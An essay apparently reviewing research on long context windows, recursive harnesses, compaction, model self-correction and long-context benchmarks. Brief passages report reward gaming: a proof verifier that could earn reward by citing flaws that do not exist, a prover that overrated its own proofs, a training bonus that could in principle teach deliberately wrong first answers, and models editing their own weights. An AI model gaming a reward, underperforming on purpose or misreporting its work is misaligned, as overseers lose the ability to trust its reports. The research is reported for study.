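The counting question comes from OOLONG, a test that Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues introduced in *Oolong* (2025). A model can pass a needle test by using one sentence, but many OOLONG questions require it to label nearly every line and then add up the labels. Some ask for counts, some ask about particular users, and some ask how the labels change over time. A numerical answer that is off by *k* earns 0.75^*k* of a point, so an error of two earns 0.56. To make sure the difficulty lay in combining labels, Bertsch and colleagues removed lines that two modest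 models both mislabelled. Most of the models they tested still scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab built OOLONG-Pairs from the same material. Each of its 20 questions asks for every pair of users who meet some condition. In one example the model found 131 qualifying users, which makes 8,515 pairs. The score, called F1, combines the share of listed pairs that are right with the share of right pairs that the model listed. The paper reports these scores, in per cent, with the average cost per question for some of them:

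| System | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 | 0.1 or less |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 36.0 | 0.1 or less |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 43.5 ($0.32) | 17.3 ($1.77) |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 48.0 ($0.61) | 23.1 ($1.02) |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 26.0 ($1.03) | 19.0 ($1.61) |

The models handled the text badly even though all of it fit in the context window. The OOLONG-Pairs example has 787 questions in 32,000 tokens, so the list of 3,182 questions would have about 130,000 tokens, and GPT-5 could take 272,000.

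Much of the improvement comes from code rather than recursion. Once a program has the list of qualifying users, a short loop lists all 8,515 pairs, whereas a model without code has to write out each one. For Qwen3-Coder, the Python session alone provided about three quarters of the gain on OOLONG-Pairs and more than half on OOLONG.

OOLONG's synthetic half, which supplied these questions, also suits the method unusually well. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that a program could label each line separately and count the results, but they defend the test by saying that ordinary users paste in a whole document and ask about it. The other half, OOLONG-real, uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, with questions about dice rolls and spells. The players digress and revise earlier events, so the text is much harder to split.

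The evidence on very long inputs comes from BrowseComp-Plus, where the answer to each question is somewhere in 1,000 documents totaling 6 to 11 million tokens. GPT-5 at depth 1 cost an average of $0.99 per question, while Zhang, Kraska and Khattab estimate that even the cheaper GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75 to read everything once, if it could. On a sample of 20 questions, GPT-5 answered all of them correctly at depth 1 and 90% at depth 0, without the extra calls. These results strongly support keeping the text outside the window, but 20 questions are too few to show that the extra calls helped.

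The paper also reports failures. In one OOLONG-Pairs run, Qwen3-Coder built its list of pairs in the first step, repeated the work five times, then ignored the stored list and wrote out a wrong answer. Its performance dropped at depth 2 because its coding errors multiplied when the models it called were also writing code. GPT-5, however, did better on OOLONG-Pairs at greater depths. The median run cost less than a plain GPT-5 call, but the average was higher because a few runs were very long.

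Some of these faults may occur because the models weren't trained to use the harness. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* describes RLM-27B, a version of Qwen3.8-27B trained to work in this harness. Across eight hard tests, it scored 26.9% higher on average than the original model in the same harness and used about half as many tokens.

### How far short contexts go

Belcak and colleagues make the broadest case against long windows. They call a context short if it stays within roughly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens, and long if it reaches about 256,000. For tasks that take many steps, they compared keeping the full history, compacting it whenever the context reached a set limit, and compacting it after every action. For long documents, they compared giving the model the text directly with storing it in files that the model could search. They mainly used Claude Opus 4.5 and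 GPT-5.6 Sol.

On six sets of many-step tasks, compaction at a set limit changed accuracy by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points for Opus and −3.3 to +4.4 for Sol, depending on the task and the limit. Even with compaction after every action, Opus scored 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, compared with 70.0% with the full history. Sol fell from 84.4% to 82.4%. On seven sets of long documents, searching files ranged from 0.4 points worse to 40 points better for Opus, and from 1 to 31 points better for Sol.

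The largest gains come from an uneven comparison. Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, so it could not have read the RULER inputs of 256,000 and 500,000 tokens in full. Sol has a larger window but apparently did not receive all the text either. BABILong hides facts in books of 64,000 to a million tokens. If its 550 questions were split equally among the five lengths, the full texts would total about 215 million tokens, but Sol's supposedly full-input runs took in only 69 million. AA-LCR is a fairer test because its documents, at about 100,000 tokens, fit in both models' windows. On that test, searching files raised Opus's score from 65% to 84% but Sol's only from 82% to 83%. It also cut the cost of Sol's runs from $37.60 to $11.60, so the main benefit for Sol, the stronger model, was the lower cost.

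Most of the many-step tasks were not long. Sol's median run on SWE-bench Verified reached 18,000 tokens with its full history, so most runs never compacted at the loosest limit. Compaction raised the cost of Sol's runs on those tasks at list prices, from $168 to $203 at the tightest limit. The savings of up to 8.8-fold that Belcak and colleagues report for such tasks are estimates of what providers could charge if they served only short windows.

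Compaction still reduced both models' accuracy on FRAMES, where the model combines facts from several Wikipedia articles. They scored 1.3 to 3.7 points lower than with full history, depending on the compaction limit. Sol also did slightly worse on command-line tasks at all but the loosest limit, and both models did slightly worse on software repairs in several programming languages at the tightest limit. A smaller open model, Qwen 3 Coder Next, fell from 53.0% to 3.6% on SWE-bench Verified with a 16,000-token limit, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between compactions.

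The FRAMES result fits the finding in *CompAct-Bench* that performance drops more on research than on programming, but the losses here are far smaller, probably because these agents could look things up again. Belcak and colleagues' results show that a strong model can do a great deal of ordinary agent work in under 50,000 tokens. They accept that long context may help on some tasks, and ByteDance's *EdgeBench*, with runs of 12 hours, is a likely example.

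### Delay, cost and missed evidence

Makers of large windows can reply that repeated calls take time and money, and that a system which selects text may select the wrong text. The best evidence for them is in *LongHarness Bench*, whose tasks Pham and colleagues designed so that much of the text looks relevant but little of it is. The inputs include sets of about 100,000 and 120,000 tokens, which a current model can read directly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy and cost per task were:

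| Task | Direct reading | Recursive language model |
|---|---|---|
| Find people who meet several conditions | 58% ($0.69) | 44% ($0.66) |
| Find memos that contradict the rest | 44% ($1.17) | 92% ($7.23) |
| Trace a chain of computations | 94% ($0.65) | 76% ($1.47) |
| Find programs that do the same thing | 44% ($0.78) | 2% ($7.86) |

Direct reading averaged 60% and the recursive model 53.5%. The recursive model did especially badly on the program task, where it cost ten times as much and got almost no answers right. But mini-swe-agent, a simple harness that gives the model files and a command line, had the best average, 68%. It found all the contradictory memos for $0.58, half the cost of reading them directly. So the results count against this recursive harness more than against keeping text in files. Weaker models gained more from harnesses. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, scored 0% by direct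 reading and 38.5% with its best harness.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), an independent replication using two open models and 20 questions per test, found similar problems. Kimi K2's score on OOLONG fell from 86.6% by itself to 60.0% as a recursive model. DeepSeek V3.2's score rose from 0% to 42.1%, but according to Wang's notes, it had found answers by itself and lost the points for giving them in the wrong format. On a needle test, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds by itself, 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. In one of the deeper runs, the model was asked for "magic numbers" hidden in the text and answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics. The samples are small, but a 25-fold delay at depth 1 on a question the model could already answer is hard to dismiss. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab attribute much of the delay in their own tests to running calls one after another, which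 better software could avoid.

Recursive calls may not help with short documents. *SEER* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained for recursive use scored 42.6 on LongBench, an older set of document tasks, while the ordinary version scored 52.3 by reading the documents directly. In Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's own tests, recursion consistently helped GPT-5 only above about 16,000 tokens.

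### What "unlimited" can fairly mean

The developer of a system that uses memory and recursive calls can fairly claim unlimited storage but not unlimited context, since each call still attends to a bounded amount of text. The system can relate two distant clauses only if it puts both into one call, or if it passes the relevant detail from one call's written output to another call.

Errors can also build up across calls, and how much they matter depends on how the system combines the results. If a model labels 3,182 lines with 99% accuracy, about 32 labels will be wrong, but that rarely changes which of two categories is more common. In the OOLONG-Pairs example, adding one wrong user to a correct list of 131 would create 131 false pairs. In a chain of 100 steps that each depend on the one before, with 99% accuracy per step, the chance that every step is right is 37% if errors are independent.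 Repeated compaction is such a chain, because anything missing from one summary is also missing from the next.

Checking intermediate results may help. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of interdependent parts. It solved 38.7% by itself and 50.6% as a recursive model. With instructions to split each problem into parts and verify every partial answer before using it, it solved 65.6%. The instructions covered several things, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from verification.

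## The case that models correct their own mistakes

GPT-5.2 improved when instructed to verify each partial answer, which suggests that models can catch errors in their own work. The case for this has grown stronger since 2024, because developers now train models to check and revise their work, which users could previously only request in a prompt. Models also do much of their work in programming, where running a program can show whether it is right. Self-correction methods differ mainly in where the information about an error comes from.

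### Asking for a critique

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) gave a single model three prompts. The first asks for a draft, the second for feedback on the draft, and the third for a revision that uses the feedback. The feedback and revision steps repeat up to four times. In one example, the model adds the numbers from 1 to *n* with a loop, comments that this is slow, and switches to the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2, with no outside information about the fault.

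The average gain over seven tasks was about 20 points. GPT-4's score rose from 15 to 45 when it had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, but only from 92.9 to 93.1 in mathematics. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics answers was that everything looked good. A wrong step in a calculation can look right, which makes it harder to spot than a missing word.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that weak prompts for the first drafts exaggerated the reported gains from self-correction. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found that simply asking models to reconsider lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 model settings on a reading test.

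A better prompt can help models revise their answers. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that asks models to restate the task, including its variables and constraints, before revising. Across puzzles, word sorting, chess and competition mathematics, this raised the average score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 73% to 78% and that of DeepSeek-R1 from 69% to 72%. The Self-Refine method lowered the same scores to 70% and 61%. The restatement may simply help a model solve the problem afresh rather than correct its first answer. In chess, o3-mini fixed enough wrong answers to gain a net 2.7 points, but it also spoiled more than half of the answers it had right, so it did poorly at identifying which answers needed changing.

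### Rewarding a better second answer

Kumar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model directly to correct its own mistakes. Their starting model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved 52.6% of a set of mathematics problems at the first attempt but 41.4% after it was asked to look for errors. Training it to imitate examples of successful corrections worked badly, because it learned to fix the mistakes in those examples rather than the ones it later made itself. In some versions, it learned to leave its first answer almost unchanged.

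Ordinary reinforcement learning led to the same collapse. On the training problems, a model can earn just as much by giving its best answer first and repeating it as by correcting a worse one. The researchers' method, SCoRe, prevents this in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward only for its second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It therefore has to learn to improve on a first answer.
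2. The model earns rewards for both answers, plus a bonus of α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Repairing an answer earns an extra α, and spoiling one costs α.

After training, the model scored 60.0% at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second. Calculated from the published shares, its repair rate rose from about 10% to 14.5%, and its damage rate fell from 30% to 2%. Nearly all the improvement in its revisions came from leaving right answers alone. The researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on programming, and that model also became much better at repair. Its score rose from 52.4% at the first attempt to 64.6% at the second, and its repair rate was 32%, up from 17% before training.

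Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1 for the bonus, which gives a wrong answer followed by a right one more reward than two right answers. Training could therefore, in principle, teach a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. There is little sign of this in the scores, since training raised first-attempt accuracy by 7.4 points in mathematics and lowered it by only 1.3 in programming.

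SCoRe also beat a baseline that used the same amount of compute. With 32 solutions per problem, a vote among fresh attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half the solutions for fresh attempts and half for corrections raised it by 10.5. Training uses an answer key to identify errors, but in use the model has only its own judgement. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for a single round of correction and warn that later rounds may work less well.

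### Backtracking before the answer

Reasoning models can correct themselves before the user sees any answer. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek produced an influential early example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a model that had only learned to continue text. As *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains, the rewards depended only on the accuracy and format of the output. During training, the model began to reconsider what it had written, often after a word such as "wait" or "alternatively".

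The rewards don't indicate which step was wrong. But a model gets the reward if it corrects its mistake before answering and usually gets nothing if the mistake carries through to the answer, so training can strengthen the habit of checking. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and that nobody had explicitly programmed the re-checking. The scores don't show how much of the gain came from corrections, since the rest of the model's reasoning may have improved too.

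*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, the researchers first trained models on a small number of examples of habits such as verification and backtracking. Even models that had lacked these habits then improved substantially with reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that the habits help cause the improvement, and that verification and backtracking matter most in this game.

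A model can write "wait" without correcting a mistake. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) describes a way to measure whether a correction took place. The researchers cut a model's reasoning at each "Wait", have the model answer 100 times from that point, and compare the share of right answers from one cut to the next. If the share rises, the reasoning in between probably helped.

### Learning to judge a proof

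Some developers train models to verify solutions as well as produce them. The two skills seem to overlap. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), small models trained only to check their own answers solved mathematics problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and sometimes better, with shorter reasoning.

The best evidence that a model can find its own errors without outside help is in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). Shao, Luo and colleagues worked on proofs, where a right final answer is not enough. Mathematicians scored a sample of AI-written proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatal flaws, and the researchers trained a verifier to predict these scores.

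The verifier could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while citing flaws that didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the flaws the verifier listed were real. With this addition, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 by the meta-verifier's own scoring.

A model that wrote proofs still tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers then changed its reward so that it had to assess its own work honestly. Apart from a check on format, the reward was

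*R* = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score.

The self-assessment score is high only if the model predicts the verifier's score and describes the flaws accurately. A model can score 0.24 overall for a worthless proof if it assesses the proof accurately, but scores 0 if it rates the proof perfect. A sound proof with an accurate assessment scores 1.

The finished model writes a proof, assesses it and revises it up to seven times, stopping early if it gives itself full marks. On problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the average proof improved as the researchers allowed more rounds. The size of the gain is uncertain because the verifier that graded these proofs was the same one the model had been trained to get high scores from.

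Human experts graded the competition results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the top human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs but could not repair them.

These scores required far more work than a single revision. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 of its analyses. One model did all the writing and checking, so no outside information entered the process. But Shao and colleagues do not separate the benefit of revising proofs from the benefit of choosing among so many attempts.

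### Running the work and reading the failure

A programming agent does not have to rely on its own judgement alone. Suppose a user asks for a function that finds the median of a list, and the agent writes this draft:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

The agent then writes two tests. The median of 3, 1 and 2 should be 2, and the function returns 2. The median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 should be 2.5, but the function returns 3. From this failure the agent works out that a list of even length has two middle values, and it rewrites the function:

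```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    m = len(s) // 2
    if len(s) % 2 == 1:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

Both tests now pass, so the agent stops. An empty list would still crash the function, but neither test covers that case. Running the program revealed the error, but the agent chose the tests and the expected results. If it had wrongly set 3 as the expected result in the second test, it would have accepted the faulty draft.

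*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) built an early version of this loop around GPT-4. The model wrote up to six tests per problem. After a failure, it wrote a short explanation of what had gone wrong, which it could read during the next attempt. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, its score rose from 80% to 91%.

To find out which part of the loop mattered, Shinn and colleagues removed the tests and the explanations in turn on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

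| Set-up | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 60% |
| Explanations without tests | 52% |
| Tests without explanations | 60% |
| Tests and explanations | 68% |

Without tests, the model could not identify which programs already worked, and it made harmful changes. Tests alone did not help either, apparently because the model did not turn the reported failures into good repairs. Each eight-point difference amounts to only four of the 50 problems.

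The loop can lower accuracy when the model's tests are bad. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77.1%, compared with 80.1% for a single attempt. About 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1% on HumanEval. Of the programs that failed its tests, 59% were correct.

The loop also works outside programming if the agent gets some sign of failure. In a simulated household, Shinn and colleagues told the agent to reflect and start again whenever it kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. It eventually completed 130 of 134 tasks. The gains on questions about Wikipedia are weaker evidence of self-correction, because the agent was told after each attempt whether its answer matched the answer key.

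Today's coding agents often work on software that already has tests, which is safer than relying on tests the agent writes itself. Anthropic's exercise in speeding up training code uses fixed checks of this kind.

Ordinary tests cover only the cases someone thought of, but Lean, a proof checker, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. A persuasive but faulty argument therefore cannot pass. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. An AI system can use Lean the way a programming agent uses tests, by reading each rejection and trying another step.

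Lean accepted AI-written proofs in autumn 2026, which shows that AI can produce research mathematics that meets an exact standard. But this does not show how the system reached the proofs. Lean may have rejected many drafts during the search, or it may have checked only the finished proof. Only the first case would be an example of a model correcting itself with outside feedback.

### Repairing a damaged copy

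When a model revises an answer, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) normally stay the same. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could change its own weights without any training. They used Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters.

The researchers made a copy of the model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix (a table of weights) with strong random noise. The copy then solved none of its test problems. The researchers asked the undamaged model to repair the copy and told it only that some values were corrupt. The model could inspect the copy's weights, write code to change them, and run the copy up to 20 times. Software blocked the usual training methods.

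The model could check each change with a paired test, in which a copy of the model answers the same practice problems with and without the change, using the same random seeds. The test counts how many answers go from wrong to right and how many go from right to wrong. Software grades the answers against a key, so the model gets external feedback.

The model first targeted the earliest layers, but its changes there did not help. It then compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median. The largest was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix and no more than about 162 times in any other matrix it examined. The model capped extreme values in that matrix and 19 others because it had misdiagnosed the damage as widespread.

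| Test | Damaged copy | After repair | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 unseen mathematics problems | 0.0% | 33.0% | 58.5% |
| 600 image problems | 7.3% | 70.2% | 84.3% |

The model used only text problems during the repair, so the copy's recovery on images suggests that the model dealt with the underlying fault. But it also made unnecessary changes to the copy. When Fan and colleagues applied only the model's change to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55.0% of the mathematics problems, almost as many as the original.

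The model that did the reasoning did not have the fault, although Fan and colleagues compare the repair to a broken robot fixing itself. The experiment shows that a model can diagnose a fault in a copy of itself, but it doesn't show that the faulty copy could do the same.

In a separate experiment, the model edited its own undamaged weights. It had eight sessions, and the software tested each edit on unseen practice problems before the model submitted it. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted edits in three. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, another raised it by 4.0 points, and the third made no clear difference. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another as recursive self-improvement would require.

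The best edit adjusted one setting in 48 layers, and fewer answers then ran out of tokens. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without giving an answer. The edit therefore seems to have helped the model finish its answers rather than improved its mathematics. Unlike a revised answer, the edit affects every later response and needs no extra computation for each one.

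A bad edit lasts just as long. A smaller, 9-billion-parameter model from the same family tested its changes only on problems it had already failed, so the tests could not detect new failures the changes caused. It submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero.

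## Whether accuracy holds as the input grows

Supporters and sceptics of long context windows agree that recent models can find a fact almost anywhere in a very long text, but they disagree about how much that proves. Subquadratic cites a model that found the hidden fact in 49 of 50 texts, each 12 million tokens long. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 96.3% on a harder retrieval test with inputs of 512,000 to 1 million tokens. Willison took that score as a sign that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems of long context.

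Sceptics reply that retrieval is the easiest task with a long text, because the answer is already in it. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval from state tracking and pattern learning. In state tracking, a model applies a series of changes to work out a result, such as the contents of a file after hundreds of edits. In pattern learning, it uses many earlier cases to predict a new one, such as a chess player's next move from that player's past games.

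### How the main tests work

In a needle test, testers hide one sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask the model a question that the sentence answers. *Context Rot* (2025), a report by Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications, gives an example that uses a collection of essays. The hidden sentence says that the best writing tip from a college classmate was to write every week, and the question is what advice the classmate gave. Testers mark the answer right or wrong, then repeat the question with the sentence at other depths and in texts of other lengths.

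This needle shares several words with the question, so a model can find it by matching words. NoLiMa, a harder version, removes the overlap. One of its questions is which character has been to Helsinki, and the only clue in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. A model may fail because it missed that sentence or because it lacks the outside knowledge that the museum is in Helsinki. Chroma notes that 72.4% of NoLiMa's items need such knowledge.

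RULER has 13 tasks: eight for retrieval, one for tracing, two for aggregation and two for question answering. In a tracing item, one line sets X1 to 12345, a later line sets X2 equal to X1, and a third sets X3 equal to X2. The model has to name every variable that equals 12345. In an aggregation item, it has to find the most common words in a long jumbled list. Mai and Attia explain in *HELM Long Context* that lengthening the question-answering tasks only adds irrelevant passages.

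A program checks each answer for the expected strings, and the overall RULER score is the average of 13 tasks, more than half of which test retrieval. A model with full marks on eleven tasks and half marks on the two aggregation tasks would still score 92.3%. An average like Savant's 92.6% at 4 million tokens is therefore weak evidence that a model can aggregate.

RULER leaves frontier models little room to improve at 128,000 tokens, its longest standard setting. Ramirez and colleagues report 99.12% for Subquadratic's earlier model, with most of the remaining errors in aggregation. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) states that frontier models have largely saturated RULER but have not yet saturated OOLONG.

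MRCR, or multi-round co-reference resolution, uses a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for many short texts and repeats some requests. In Mai and Attia's example, the final instruction is to return the second poem about tapirs, preceded by a string of random characters. An answer without the string scores 0. Otherwise, a program measures how closely the answer matches the original poem, on a scale from 0 to 1. An MRCR score of 96% is therefore an average similarity, not the share of questions that the model answered perfectly.

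OpenAI tested Astra on the eight-needle version, in which the conversation contains eight identical requests and the model can tell the replies apart only by their order. Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, so this test too is close to its ceiling, at least for that model.

GraphWalks gives a model a long list of one-way links between points with random names. Suppose the links run from A to B, A to C, B to D and C to E. In a breadth-first item, the model might have to list the points exactly two steps from A, which are D and E. In a "parents" item, it lists the points that link directly to a given one. The score is F1, as in OOLONG-Pairs, so both missing and extra points lower it.

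Agentpedia, a developers' site that takes its figures from Anthropic's system card, reports that at 1 million tokens Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on parents items but 79.4 on breadth-first items. The model's score at a given length therefore depends on the type of question. A parents item needs only one pass through the list, while each step of a breadth-first search depends on the results of the previous step.

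Tests on real documents are closer to ordinary use. LongBench v2 has four-option multiple-choice questions about material such as novels, reports and code. For example, a model might read several years of a company's reports and choose which of four explanations for a fall in profit the reports support. The score is the percentage of correct answers, so random guessing earns about 25%.

In AA-LCR, a test run by Artificial Analysis, the model writes an answer and another model compares it with a reference answer. A typical task might be to find which companies in a set of reports had rising revenue but shrinking staff. Every input has roughly 100,000 tokens, so the test cannot show how accuracy changes with length. Savant and GPT-6 Luna score about 84%. The model marketplace Opper lists 81% for GPT-6 Astra on a test it calls "Long-context reasoning", which is probably AA-LCR or a successor.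 If so, Astra does worse at reasoning over 100,000 tokens than at retrieving from nearly a million.

HELMET, an earlier project led by Yen, tests seven kinds of task, each with its own score, including summarizing, answering with citations, and ranking passages by their relevance to a query. A ranking scores high if it puts the most relevant passages first. Yen and colleagues measured recall with parts of RULER and HELMET and found that the leading commercial models scored close to the maximum at 512,000 tokens.

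### From one fact to three thousand

Suppose a model reads any single entry in a long list correctly 99.9% of the time. It would look flawless on a needle test. If a task depends on 3,000 entries and the errors are independent, the chance that it reads all of them correctly is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. To have an even chance of a perfect result, the model would need to be right 99.977% of the time on each entry.

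A few mistakes hardly matter when the model only has to say which of two categories is more common, as in the OOLONG counting question. But if the model has to track a ball that each entry moves between cups, a single mistake can make the answer wrong.

Verma measured this difference on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with 30 trials at each length. At 28,000 tokens, the model returned the hidden strings in all 30 trials and found the most common words in 27. It correctly followed a value through six assignments in 10 trials, compared with all 30 at 2,000 tokens. Verma also describes a faulty needle test in which the model seemed to do far better with eight needles than with four. The program that built the texts had put more of the eight needles near the end, where they were easier to find.

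Yen and colleagues found a similar gap in much stronger models. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and three other commercial models on 12 sets of tasks at 512,000 tokens, with 50 samples from each set. In one task, the model reads a long list of swaps between cups and has to report where the balls end up. Another involves adding, removing and swapping coins between piles. In a third, the model has to work out how a new order would trade on a simulated stock exchange. On these three tasks, the models often did no better than a naive strategy such as guessing, and sometimes did worse.

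A person with enough time could solve all three perfectly, and so could a short program. Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code, to test what a model can do by reading the text itself. Their result is therefore bad news for a lawyer or manager who pastes in a long record of changes and asks for the current state, but it matters less to a programmer whose agent can write a simulation.

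### Usable length depends on the threshold

In symbols, a model's usable length on a given task is

*L*\* = max { *L* : *M*(*L*) ≥ *τ* }.

Here *M*(*L*) is the score at input length *L* on one task with one set-up, and *τ* is the threshold.

If a model scores 96, 90, 78 and 55 at 8,000, 128,000, 512,000 and 1 million tokens, its usable length depends on the rule used to define it. If the user needs a score of at least 85, the usable length is 128,000 tokens. If the model must keep 80% of its short-input score, the threshold is 0.8 × 96, or 76.8, and the usable length is 512,000 tokens. A seller could quote 512,000 and a sceptic 128,000 from the same results.

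Neither figure is the exact point at which the model fails. Under the 85-point rule, the score crosses the threshold somewhere between 128,000 and 512,000 tokens, and Verma recommends reporting that range. The formula also assumes scores fall steadily, but Yen and colleagues found that strong models sometimes improved at pattern learning with moderately longer inputs before they declined, so shorter lengths are worth checking too.

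Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, provide real scores to which both rules can apply. Their test has 15 office and data tasks for agents. In one, the agent has to collect final-exam details from a university's course site and from email, then put them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while the amount of material in the course site and mailbox grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. There are 75 runs at each length, and a script counts a run as a success only if the final state is right. Some of the success rates, in per cent, were:

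| Model | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

With a threshold of 85%, Opus 4.5 has a usable length of only 8,000 tokens, since it scored 84.0% at 16,000, and GPT-5.2 has no usable length. If the threshold is instead 80% of each model's short-input score, both models reach 32,000 tokens, although Opus 4.5 succeeds 84% of the time at that length and GPT-5.2 succeeds 60% of the time. A relative threshold measures how well a model keeps its ability, so it can make a model that starts from a low score look better than it is.

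Some runs exceeded the model's context window, which was 200,000 tokens for Opus 4.5 and 130,000 for DeepSeek V3.2, and Zeng and colleagues cut off the oldest text in those runs. This truncation cannot be the main reason for Gemini 3 Flash's decline, because its window is about a million tokens. The agents also became less thorough. Beyond 96,000 tokens, most of them stopped making more tool calls even though there was more to read, so some of the evidence probably never entered the context.

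### Longer inputs and harder questions

Defenders of long windows can object that many of these tests get harder as the input gets longer. In GraphWalks, a longer input means a larger graph to search. In LOCA-bench, it can mean more courses and exams to record. If the number of items grows in proportion to the length and each item carries the same risk of error, Opus 4.5's 96% success rate at 8,000 tokens implies 72% at 64,000 tokens (0.96⁸) and 52% at 128,000 (0.96¹⁶). The model scored 65.3% and 34.0%. On these assumptions, the extra items would account for most of the decline, but the unexplained part grows with length. The assumptions are only a rough guide, because they would put GPT-5.2 below 1% at 128,000 tokens, where it scored 38.7%.

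Chroma designed its 2025 experiments to meet this objection. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The needle experiments kept the question and the hidden sentence the same and changed only the amount of surrounding text. The models still became less reliable as the text grew, and declined faster when the hidden sentence was less similar to the question. Adding one misleading sentence, such as a professor's tip to write every day, lowered accuracy further, and adding four lowered it more.

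In another experiment, Chroma used 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Each model answered once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did significantly better with the short version. The question and the evidence were the same both times, so the extra text must have caused the difference. But some of that text looked relevant, so the experiment measures the effect of distraction as well as length.

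Chroma's business benefits if developers conclude that they should select text carefully, and the models it tested are now more than a year old. But *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that two newer Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, also lost accuracy on much shorter inputs, as the length grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. They did worst when the sentence they needed was near the middle of the input. Chroma found no clear effect of position in its needle test, so the importance of position seems to depend on the task.

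Pattern learning gives the strongest reason to think that length itself reduces accuracy. A longer list of swaps is harder to track, but a longer record of a chess player's games should make the next move easier to predict because it provides more evidence. Yen and colleagues found that most models did not use the extra evidence, and that performance eventually fell. Across all the models they tested, as the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, some scores on state tracking and pattern learning dropped by as much as 80% of their starting value, while recall stayed fairly steady.

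The reverse mistake is to blame length for failures that have another cause. CL-bench, by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), has 1,899 tasks based on material that models could not have learned in training, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone system. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average input has only 10,400 tokens, so this low score does not show that models cannot use long contexts.

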